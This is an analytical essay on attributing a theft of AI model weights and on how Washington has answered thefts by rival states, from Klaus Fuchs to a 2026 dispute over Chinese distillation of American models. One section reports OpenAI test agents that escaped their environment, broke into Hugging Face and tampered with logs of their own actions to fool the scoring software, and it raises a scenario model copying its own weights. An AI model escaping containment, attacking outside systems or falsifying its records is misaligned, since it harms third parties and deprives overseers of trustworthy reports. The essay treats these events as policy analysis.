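Officials might even accuse China of a theft that never took place because a Chinese model had suddenly improved. Suppose they initially see a 20% chance that China has stolen the weights, and expect a sudden improvement 90% of the time after a theft and 30% of the time without one. Seeing the improvement should then raise their estimate to 43%. If they expected an improvement only 5% of the time without a theft, the estimate would rise to 82%.

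The numbers are invented, but they show how much a judgment of theft depends on what officials think Chinese laboratories can do unaided. An official who underestimates those laboratories will be too quick to attribute their advances to theft. GLM-5.3 reached the same class of hacking ability as Anthropic's Mythos in less than six months, which suggests that catching up quickly is not very strong evidence of a break-in by itself.

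### Testing whether a model is a copy

The best way to check whether a model is a stolen copy is to compare its weights with the original's. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same text. An exact copy has identical weights, and a copy given some further training usually stays much closer to the original than chance would allow. A thief can disguise a copy by rearranging its parts without changing its answers, but testers can look for patterns that survive the rearrangement. With enough retraining, the resemblance may become too weak to prove copying.

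Comparing two models' weights does not always settle whether one was derived from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a suspicious statistical resemblance between two publicly downloadable models, one from Huawei and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied that it had built its model on Alibaba's. If the Chinese model were secret, American investigators would first have to obtain a copy. Spies able to do that might find it easier to read the engineers' messages about where the model came from.

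Testers who lack the weights can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. This worked in 2024 with Llama3-V, a model from a team that included Stanford students. The Chinese company ModelBest pointed out that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo slips, an ability ModelBest had given its own model using unpublished data, and that the two models made the same mistakes. The team then withdrew Llama3-V. A developer can also plant a quirk deliberately, for example by training a model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase.

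Similar answers are weaker evidence of stolen weights when the owner sells access to the model. A rival that trains on the model's outputs can pick up its style, its errors and sometimes its name, so testers may be unable to tell distillation from a copy of the weights. This would be easier with Agent-2 because OpenBrain has not released it, but DeepCent has no reason to let American testers question its copy.

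Even a perfect match would prove only that DeepCent has the model, not who took the file from OpenBrain or whether Beijing ordered the theft. Together with other intelligence, though, a match would make an innocent explanation very hard to believe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face suffered a highly skilled break-in, and the culprit turned out to be an autonomous AI system rather than a state or a criminal. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how the system had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind it.

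OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* reports that on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents were the attackers, and that it said so publicly a day later. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards reduced, and that the models had escaped from the test environment. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

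Some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity would have been misleading. Rid and Buchanan note that thieves who go after credit card details are probably criminals, because these are easy to sell. Hugging Face's chief science officer said that this intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Rid and Buchanan also suggest that repeated attacks on the same target may be the work of a large organisation whose staff have confused instructions. Forlini reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, many after others had already found a way in.

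An analyst with only those clues might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. Hugging Face wisely did not name a suspect. Investigators also can't count on an AI system to leave an accurate record of its actions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which studied the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions to fool the software scoring their test.

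The incident weakens the inference that an attack requiring a certain level of skill came from a government. Suppose that governments used to carry out 80 out of every 100 attacks at that level, and everyone else carried out 20. If AI lets everyone else carry out four times as many, governments are responsible for only half of the new total, even though they attack as often as before. These figures are also made up, but it is hard to dispute that the inference becomes weaker, because it depended on few others being able to carry out such attacks.

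Officials made a similar mistake long before AI agents existed. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Senior officials suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them.

Agent-2 itself is another possible suspect in the theft at OpenBrain. A month earlier in the scenario, the company's safety team found that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, so it could have caused an unusual transfer of its own weights. OpenBrain would have to rule this out before calling the White House about a foreign attack, but nobody in the chapter mentions it. The possibility no longer seems far-fetched. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of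 its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for that attack, it described a separate case in which an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. When reporters asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether its agents might have hacked more systems than the company knew of, he answered, "There could be, yeah," Fortune (2026) reports.

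The comparison is limited because OpenAI's agents wanted to do well in a test and had no buyer or government waiting for the results, whereas a model that starts running in a Chinese data centre has an obvious beneficiary. The OpenAI case was also solved after about ten days because the company searched its own records and admitted responsibility. The Chinese government would do neither, so American investigators would have to find the evidence themselves.

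### What a president may know in secret

Most of these difficulties affect people who have only the evidence the thieves left behind. A president also has intelligence agencies, whose wider range of sources Rid and Buchanan consider one of the main reasons capable states are better at attribution than even the best private companies. In the late 1990s, intruders stole files from the Pentagon, NASA and other American organisations in a campaign that investigators called Moonlight Maze. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence then added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial photographs, which it used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment at suspected buildings. Investigators eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

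A government can also seem overconfident about who was responsible because its sources are secret. Many experts doubted the FBI when it blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. A month later, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years before the attack.

The theft of a leading model should be relatively easy for intelligence agencies to attribute. Governments put more effort into attribution when the damage is greater, and few losses would seem greater to the White House. The thief also has to get the model running on many chips, which takes DeepCent about a month. During that time, hundreds of people might discuss the work or change how they do their jobs, giving American intelligence many chances to learn that DeepCent has the model. Even if evidence from OpenBrain's servers didn't identify the thief, the White House could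 plausibly have at least moderate confidence within several weeks that China was responsible.

But American agencies did not foresee the February operation, so it's unclear how much they could see afterwards. Secret judgements can also be wrong. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it wasn't. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts tend to find the culprit they expect. They imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. Officials who already see China as their main AI rival could make a similar mistake, and fewer people could correct them if the judgement were secret.

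How sure a president has to be depends on what he wants to do. He can order better security without knowing who the thief was. Covert sabotage of DeepCent doesn't require him to convince the public, so moderate confidence might be enough, though a mistake would mean attacking a nuclear power for a theft it didn't commit. Moving forces around Taiwan would be visible to everyone, so allies and Congress would ask for the reason, and he might be unable to show them the best evidence without revealing to Beijing how American intelligence obtained it.

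## How Washington answered earlier thefts by rival states

American presidents have often been fairly sure which rival state was behind a theft. They mostly responded with criminal charges, sanctions or expulsions of diplomats, and sometimes made no public response. The closest precedent for the plot of *AI 2027* is from early 1950, when President Truman learned that a physicist had passed nuclear secrets to Moscow. Five weeks later he secretly sped up work on the hydrogen bomb.

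### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked from 1944 to 1946 as part of a British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb and what he knew of early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful. Security staff at Los Alamos read mail and listened to phone calls but caught no spies there, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). The FBI and British intelligence did not identify Fuchs until August 1949, according to a memo by the American codebreaking agency AFSA (1950).

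That same month the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

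McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to two presidents, described Truman's decision in The New York Review of Books. By 19 January 1950 Truman thought the chiefs' position made sense. On 31 January he met his three senior advisers for seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the project. The same day he ordered a review of American strategy. His directive, reprinted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, refers to the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability" but does not mention spying.

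The theft probably did not cause the decision. Fuchs had signed a confession in London four days before the meeting, but the news seems to have reached Truman only after he had decided. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses FBI records to date the news to 1 February, the day after Truman's announcement. David Lilienthal, one of the three advisers at the meeting, wrote "The roof fell in today" in his diary when he heard about Fuchs on 2 February. That entry is hard to reconcile with Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, in which Truman's advisers tensely discuss Fuchs on 31 January. An article on the Oxford University Press blog also has Truman learning of the confession before he decided. Even if somebody did tell Truman in the last days of January, the chiefs had already persuaded him.

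The theft had more influence on Truman's next decision. Some newspapers reported that Fuchs had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and a leading senator said Fuchs had saved the Soviet programme "perhaps a year or more". On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the weapon, although scientists did not yet know whether they could build one. Galison and Bernstein think that fears about Fuchs contributed to the order, as did a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve in a war. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, also conclude that the case "definitely influenced" the March order, but leave open whether it affected the January one. The theft seems to have sped up a project that Truman had already approved.

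Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb was wrong. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that every important point of the 1946 programme had been mistaken. If the Soviets had followed it, they would have wasted a lot of effort. Oppenheimer had suspected as much in February 1950, but other officials assumed the worst. The White House could similarly overestimate the harm from the theft of an AI model, for instance by assuming that China had enough chips to use it fully.

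Fuchs's information about the atomic bomb was correct, and it helped the Soviet Union. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer that spying had saved his country one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution to his own field's greatest success. But if he was right, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951, and the American debate about the hydrogen bomb would probably have started later. The theft may therefore have hastened Truman's January decision even though he had not yet heard of Fuchs, much as the undetected October theft speeds up the American programme in the AI Futures Project's second scenario.

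Truman did not openly retaliate against the Soviet Union for the spying. Fuchs spent nine years in a British prison, and the United States executed two members of a related spy ring, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, in 1953. Talks about resuming nuclear cooperation with Britain collapsed, so Britain arguably suffered more than the Soviet Union did. The news also didn't make the American public more eager to race. At the end of January 1950, about half of Americans wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before building the hydrogen bomb, and by March 68% did. Several prominent physicists had campaigned against the weapon in the meantime, which may explain much of the change.

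The Fuchs case is thus decent evidence that a theft can make the United States race harder, but not that a president would attack the thief.

### Chinese and Russian hacking since 2008

In more recent cases the thieves were usually hackers.

| Case | What the spies took | When Washington knew | US response | Did it escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin, 2008–2014 | Data on the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters | By mid-2014 | Jailed one Chinese businessman | No |
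| Five Chinese army officers | Trade secrets and emails from five companies and a union | By May 2014 | Charged the officers, who have never stood trial | Slightly: China suspended cooperation on cyber issues |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Records of more than 22 million people, including security clearance files | April 2015 | Tightened security | Not in public |
| SolarWinds | Emails and files from nine federal agencies and up to about 100 companies | December 2020 | Imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian officials | Somewhat: Russia expelled ten Americans |
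| Microsoft Exchange | Emails from organisations around the world | Early 2021 | Accused China jointly with allies and announced charges over older hacking | No |
| Salt Typhoon | Call records, some politicians' calls and wiretap data from at least nine telecoms companies | 2024 | Sanctioned one Chinese company and offered a reward for information | No |

Of these, the Su Bin case most resembles weights theft, because private companies lost designs with obvious military value. Su, who worked in the aviation industry, told hackers in the Chinese air force which files to take from Boeing and other contractors. The hackers claimed to have 630,000 files on the C-17 alone, or 65 gigabytes, according to The Register (2016). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*, the group addressed reports on its work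 to the General Staff of the Chinese army, so American officials had good evidence of whom the theft was for. Yet the only visible punishment was Su's 46-month prison sentence. He had faced up to 30 years before his plea deal, according to CBS News' *Chinese businessman sentenced in U.S. hacking case*. Even this modest response may have provoked China. A few weeks after Canadian police arrested Su at Washington's request, China detained a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border, which many observers saw as retaliation.

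The Obama administration charged the five officers in May 2014 partly to persuade other governments to accept a rule that states may spy to protect their security but not to enrich their companies. Holder said in *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges* that the United States does not collect intelligence to give its companies an advantage. Tandon (2014) reported that Beijing summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

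In April 2015 President Obama gave himself the power to sanction foreign hackers, and that September he called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Nine days later he and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. Washington had not yet sanctioned anyone under the new power, as Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) note in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. The threat of sanctions had led to a negotiation, but nobody in *AI 2027* tries to negotiate in the weeks after the model weights are stolen.

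It is less clear that the agreement worked. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators he "wasn't optimistic", according to CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal*. The security company FireEye later reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictment and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese army may have contributed to it. By the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

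Stealing model weights could fall on either side of Obama's distinction between commercial theft and spying for national security. The weights are a company's trade secret, so Washington could treat their theft as commercial and bring charges or impose sanctions. But Beijing could reply that it took them for its national security, as American agencies presumably would if a Chinese laboratory were ahead.

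Officials chose not to formally accuse China of the OPM breach, partly because the evidence would have revealed how American intelligence worked, according to SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*. They also appear not to have tried to corrupt or destroy the stolen copy. At the end of July 2015, the *New York Times* reported that the administration had decided it must retaliate but was struggling to find a way to do so without setting off a growing cyber conflict. No retaliation was ever made public.

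President Biden's response to SolarWinds was stronger. In April 2021 he expelled ten officials from Russia's diplomatic mission, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of Russian government debt. He was also punishing Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, so it is hard to say how much of this he would have done over the hacking alone. Biden said he could have gone further but did not want to start "a cycle of escalation". Three months later he responded more mildly to the Exchange hack, imposing no sanctions on China.

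A president can fail to escalate after a serious theft, even one that targeted him personally, and his administration may not insist on better security either. During the 2024 election campaign, the Salt Typhoon hackers, whom American officials linked to China's Ministry of State Security, targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction the ministry, for fear of upsetting a trade truce with China. A month earlier the Federal Communications Commission had withdrawn a ruling, made in response to the hack, that required phone companies to secure their networks.

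The first Trump administration was harsher in July 2020, when it closed the Chinese consulate in Houston and said it was protecting American intellectual property. China closed the American consulate in Chengdu three days later. The pandemic and the trade war had already badly damaged relations, and officials were responding to years of spying rather than to any one theft.

### Why governments put up with spying

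The simplest reason for this restraint is that the United States does the same thing. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said that he didn't blame the Chinese for taking the OPM files and would have done the same "in a heartbeat". Clapper told senators that the breach was "theft or espionage" and not an attack, according to Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* (2015). A few months earlier he had said that you had to "kind of salute the Chinese", according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*. A government that punishes spying severely also invites the same treatment for its own spies. One American security official worried that if the United States charged Chinese intelligence officers over the breach, China would start charging NSA staff.

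Retaliation also can't return what the spies took. Obama couldn't have made 22 million people's records secret again by striking back at China, and a counterattack might have done him more harm than the theft had. Destructive attacks are different, because a government that tolerates them may soon face more. After North Korea's destructive attack on Sony Pictures, apparently meant to stop the release of a film, Obama added sanctions. He responded more harshly than he did to the OPM breach, although the attack did far less damage to national security.

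Scholars of cyber conflict have found similar restraint more widely. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness looked at 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011. Only 20 pairs had used cyber operations against each other, and the incidents were mostly minor. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans and found them less willing to support using force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage.

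Hacking is also ill-suited to immediate retaliation. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that attackers often need months to get into a target's systems, can't be sure what effect their attacks will have, and rarely do lasting harm. In *AI 2027*, the President's cyberattacks on DeepCent likewise do no serious immediate damage.

Some think restraint is unwise. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, objected in 2015 that China could now spy on a far greater scale than in the Cold War and face fewer consequences. Clapper, despite his admiration, said such thefts would continue until the United States could deter them (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). Salt Typhoon suggests they were right that the spying would continue. If enough officials come to see restraint as unwise, past restraint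 will be a poor guide to how the next president behaves.

The public record may also leave out the responses most like those in *AI 2027*, because sabotage is usually secret. In 1981 France told President Reagan that it had a source inside the KGB, whose documents showed how Soviet spies were stealing Western technology on a huge scale. Gus Weiss, a White House official, proposed using the spies' list of wanted technology to supply them with sabotaged versions. In *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article for a CIA journal, Weiss said that the Soviets then acquired doctored computer chips, flawed turbines and defective factory plans. Weiss was describing an operation he took part in, and historians have disputed some of the more dramatic stories about it. Still, the case shows that the Reagan administration was willing to answer theft with covert sabotage, and that the public might not learn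 of such a response for more than a decade.

### Whether a stolen model would be different

A defender of the theft plot can argue that most of these cases are poor precedents. No one in Washington thought that personnel files, emails or call records could decide a contest between great powers within months. If officials believed that about a stolen AI model, they might respond in a way they would never have considered for OPM. Six mild responses to lesser thefts would then be a misleading base rate, and adding more cases like them would not correct it.

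The aircraft files stolen in the Su Bin case had military value, but China still had to build engines, factories and prototypes before it could fly anything, and the United States had years to respond. In the AI 2027 scenario, however, DeepCent needs only about a month to run the stolen Agent-2 model efficiently.

The objection does not apply to Fuchs. In February 1950 American officials feared that he had given Moscow a head start on a weapon that could decide a war, and Truman responded more strongly than any later president did to the hacking cases. But he put the effort into America's own weapons and did not strike at the Soviet programme, even though the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first. A president facing China in 2027 would have a much smaller advantage, which should make him more careful.

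Truman had little to gain from sabotage. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, and Soviet scientists had long since absorbed what he told them. In *AI 2027*, the President learns of the theft within hours, while DeepCent is still trying to run the model. He can't delete every copy, but he can try to disrupt the data centres China needs to use it, and each week of delay makes the stolen model less valuable. The argument that retaliation can't undo a theft was convincing for the OPM files but is much weaker for a model stolen that morning. If OpenBrain had discovered the theft four months later, the President's position would have been closer to Truman's.

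## The 2026 dispute over Chinese firms copying American models

A 2026 dispute over distillation is the nearest thing to a real test of scenarios in which stolen weights lead the US to escalate. American AI companies, and then American security agencies, accused Chinese companies of copying leading American models, and the Trump administration had to decide how to respond. The test is imperfect because distillation leaves the weights on the owner's servers. A company that notices the copying can close the accounts involved, and any benefit to the imitator comes gradually and is hard for outsiders to measure.

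### From suspicion to disclosure

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions. Microsoft's security researchers had already observed people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

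Three American developers gave more details in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

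Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers that control large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. A single request to act as an expert data analyst looked harmless, and the copying became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

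Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence", mainly by examining the technical data attached to the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that version within 24 hours.

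Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the accusation, but the details about individual researchers are hard to explain innocently, and other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic needed such details because traffic from a reseller proves little by itself. The resellers also serve students, professors, software developers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare.

### The government's accusations

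The US government began to act formally in April 2026, about 15 months after Sacks's remark. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to identify and publicly list the companies behind copying campaigns, and would let the President freeze their assets. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, signed a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum did not name any companies (Defense One, 2026).

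In the memorandum, the administration promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them improve their defences. It named no specific punishments, saying only that it would "explore a range of measures". A day later the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Chinese embassy had already denied the accusations, TechRadar reported.

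These warnings did not stop the copying. In a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June, Anthropic described a campaign that ran from 22 April, the day of the House committee's vote, to 5 June. Euronext reports that operators whom Anthropic tied to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, more than in the three earlier campaigns combined. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have.

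The letter became public two weeks later. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic also asked Congress in the letter to restrict China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that developers could share information about the copying.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) points out that he did not explain how the government knew. But he described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Anthropic is unlikely to have learned of this platform from its own records, so American intelligence may have been a source.

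The strongest accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), and said the copying went back to at least late 2024. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

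The advisory also judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it, because a government can know what its companies are doing and let them continue. After almost two years of copying, American agencies had publicly identified the companies but had not said that the Chinese state was responsible.

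### What Washington did and what it only proposed

The table lists the main American measures up to early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Stated connection with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | In effect since 23 April | Direct |
| Warnings to other governments and message to Beijing | Sent around 24 April | Direct |
| Joint advisory naming six companies | Out since 8 September | Direct |
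| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Through a House committee in April, but not yet law in mid-November | Direct |
| Bill for federal guidance on distillation | Proposal from October | Direct |
| Export blacklisting of Chinese laboratories for distillation | Still only a proposal in mid-November | Direct |
| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian federal agencies | Order dated 24 July, public in October | None in the law behind it, which concerns supply-chain security |
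| Sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding | In force since 19 October | None; they answer the theft of Google's secrets |
| Licences for remote use of American chips | In force since 19 November | None in the official announcement |

The government's only responses to distillation were a policy statement, diplomatic warnings and technical advice. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. American suppliers need a hard-to-get licence to sell to companies on that list. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Washington to use the list and Congress to pass the House bill. The October proposal, described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation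 attacks* (2026), would help companies defend themselves rather than punish anyone.

Legal difficulties explain some of this. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls did not cover distillation. The law behind the sanctions on Ding's network punishes the theft of trade secrets, and it is unclear whether a court would count a model's answers to its users as trade secrets. Just Security therefore recommends starting with the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens national security.

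But the administration had also hesitated where the law was not an obstacle. In 2025, a committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the administration did not list them because it feared a confrontation with Beijing. Officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, a more serious charge than distillation.

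A listing also probably would not have stopped the copying. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and 20 months later the joint advisory still named it. The Entity List limits what a company can buy from American suppliers, but it does little to stop the company from querying Claude through a reseller.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek ban also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. The ban doesn't apply to the government's national security systems, and DeepSeek loses only whatever business it had with civilian agencies. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the sanctions over that theft target Ding's company and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, which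 invests in Chinese start-ups. They came almost three years after Google discovered the theft.

The chip rule is much more likely to hurt Chinese companies. They had been renting American chips in data centres abroad because they could not import the best ones. Data centres now need a licence before they can use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

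Distillation may have contributed to the rule, since Anthropic had asked for tighter limits on computing power in June. But BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presents it as closing a gap in existing chip controls. Members of Congress had complained about that gap since at least 2025. The administration was also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Washington might well have issued the same rule even if nobody had distilled an American model.

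The American companies may have done more about distillation than their government. The Business Times cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards had helped to delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model. One such safeguard, which Anthropic introduced in October, stops users from editing the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. This account of the delay, which comes from a single anonymous source, also supports the agencies' claim that distillation was important to at least one of the six companies.

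### China's denials and threats

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations throughout. In July it said that some Chinese models came out at about the same time as the leading American ones, that American companies also distilled Chinese models, and that Washington was practising "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The timing is weak evidence against copying, because a company can distil an older American model while building a new one of its own. The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss, because American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and use distillation themselves.

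The day after the September advisory, the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In October it objected to the federal ban and the sanctions over Google's secrets, and promised "all necessary measures" but announced none, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Both statements also asked for talks. The two countries' leaders had already agreed to hold talks on AI.

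China's most effective way to carry out such threats, according to Just Security, would be to restrict exports of rare earth minerals. It has done so before, and the United States can't easily replace these minerals. The risk of new restrictions gives Washington a practical reason to be careful about punishing any Chinese AI company, whatever the offence.

### Comparison with the February theft in *AI 2027*

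| Link | Distillation, 2024–2026 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone noticed | At most 49 days in Alibaba's case; not public for DeepSeek and Moonshot | The same morning |
| Who noticed | Microsoft in 2024, later the developers themselves | OpenBrain's AI monitor |
| How the culprit became known | Companies traced accounts to laboratories; agencies later named six and judged Beijing likely aware | "Unmistakable" signs of a state operation |
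| Time until the government answered | After the February disclosures, 59 days to a memorandum and 197 to the advisory | Within the same month |
| Strength of the answer | Warnings, with no penalty expressly for distillation | Cyberattacks, and forces moved around Taiwan |

The slower detection of distillation is weak evidence about how quickly a theft of weights would be noticed, because distillation requests are mixed in with ordinary customers' requests and a large file transfer is not. Tracing those responsible was probably easier than it would be after a theft, because the Chinese companies had to send requests to Anthropic's servers for weeks, and each request left a record.

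The developers' openness is also a poor guide to what they would do after losing their weights. A company that announces that rivals are copying its model advertises the model's quality and can blame the rivals, but announcing that spies have taken the weights would reveal a failure of its own security. The developers also wanted something from Congress when they wrote to it, which gave them another reason to be open.

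The government's pace is more informative. By late February, officials had accounts from three leading companies, one of which had traced requests to particular employees of a Chinese laboratory. They still took two months to issue a memorandum that named nobody, and more than six months to publish the joint advisory. Distillation may not have seemed urgent, but officials also had to check the companies' evidence and agree on what to say in public, as they would after a theft.

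### Two readings of a mild response

The dispute could be read as evidence that the US would respond just as mildly to a theft of model weights. The same administration faced the same rival over the same technology, and although it called the copying a threat to national security, it held back, at least partly to protect a trade truce. When Trump discussed the delay in restricting Megaspeed in November, he suggested that his commerce secretary might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. He added, "We're having a very good relationship with China right now", according to ABC News. A president who thinks this way might also prefer to handle a theft quietly.

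On the other reading, we can infer little about how the US would respond to a greater offence from how it responded to a lesser one. The same objection applies to the older espionage cases. Distillation is a common technique, its legal status is unclear, and it happens gradually, so no single event forced the President to decide how to respond. The companies could also reduce the damage themselves by improving their safeguards. None of this would be true if Chinese intelligence copied the weights of the best American model.

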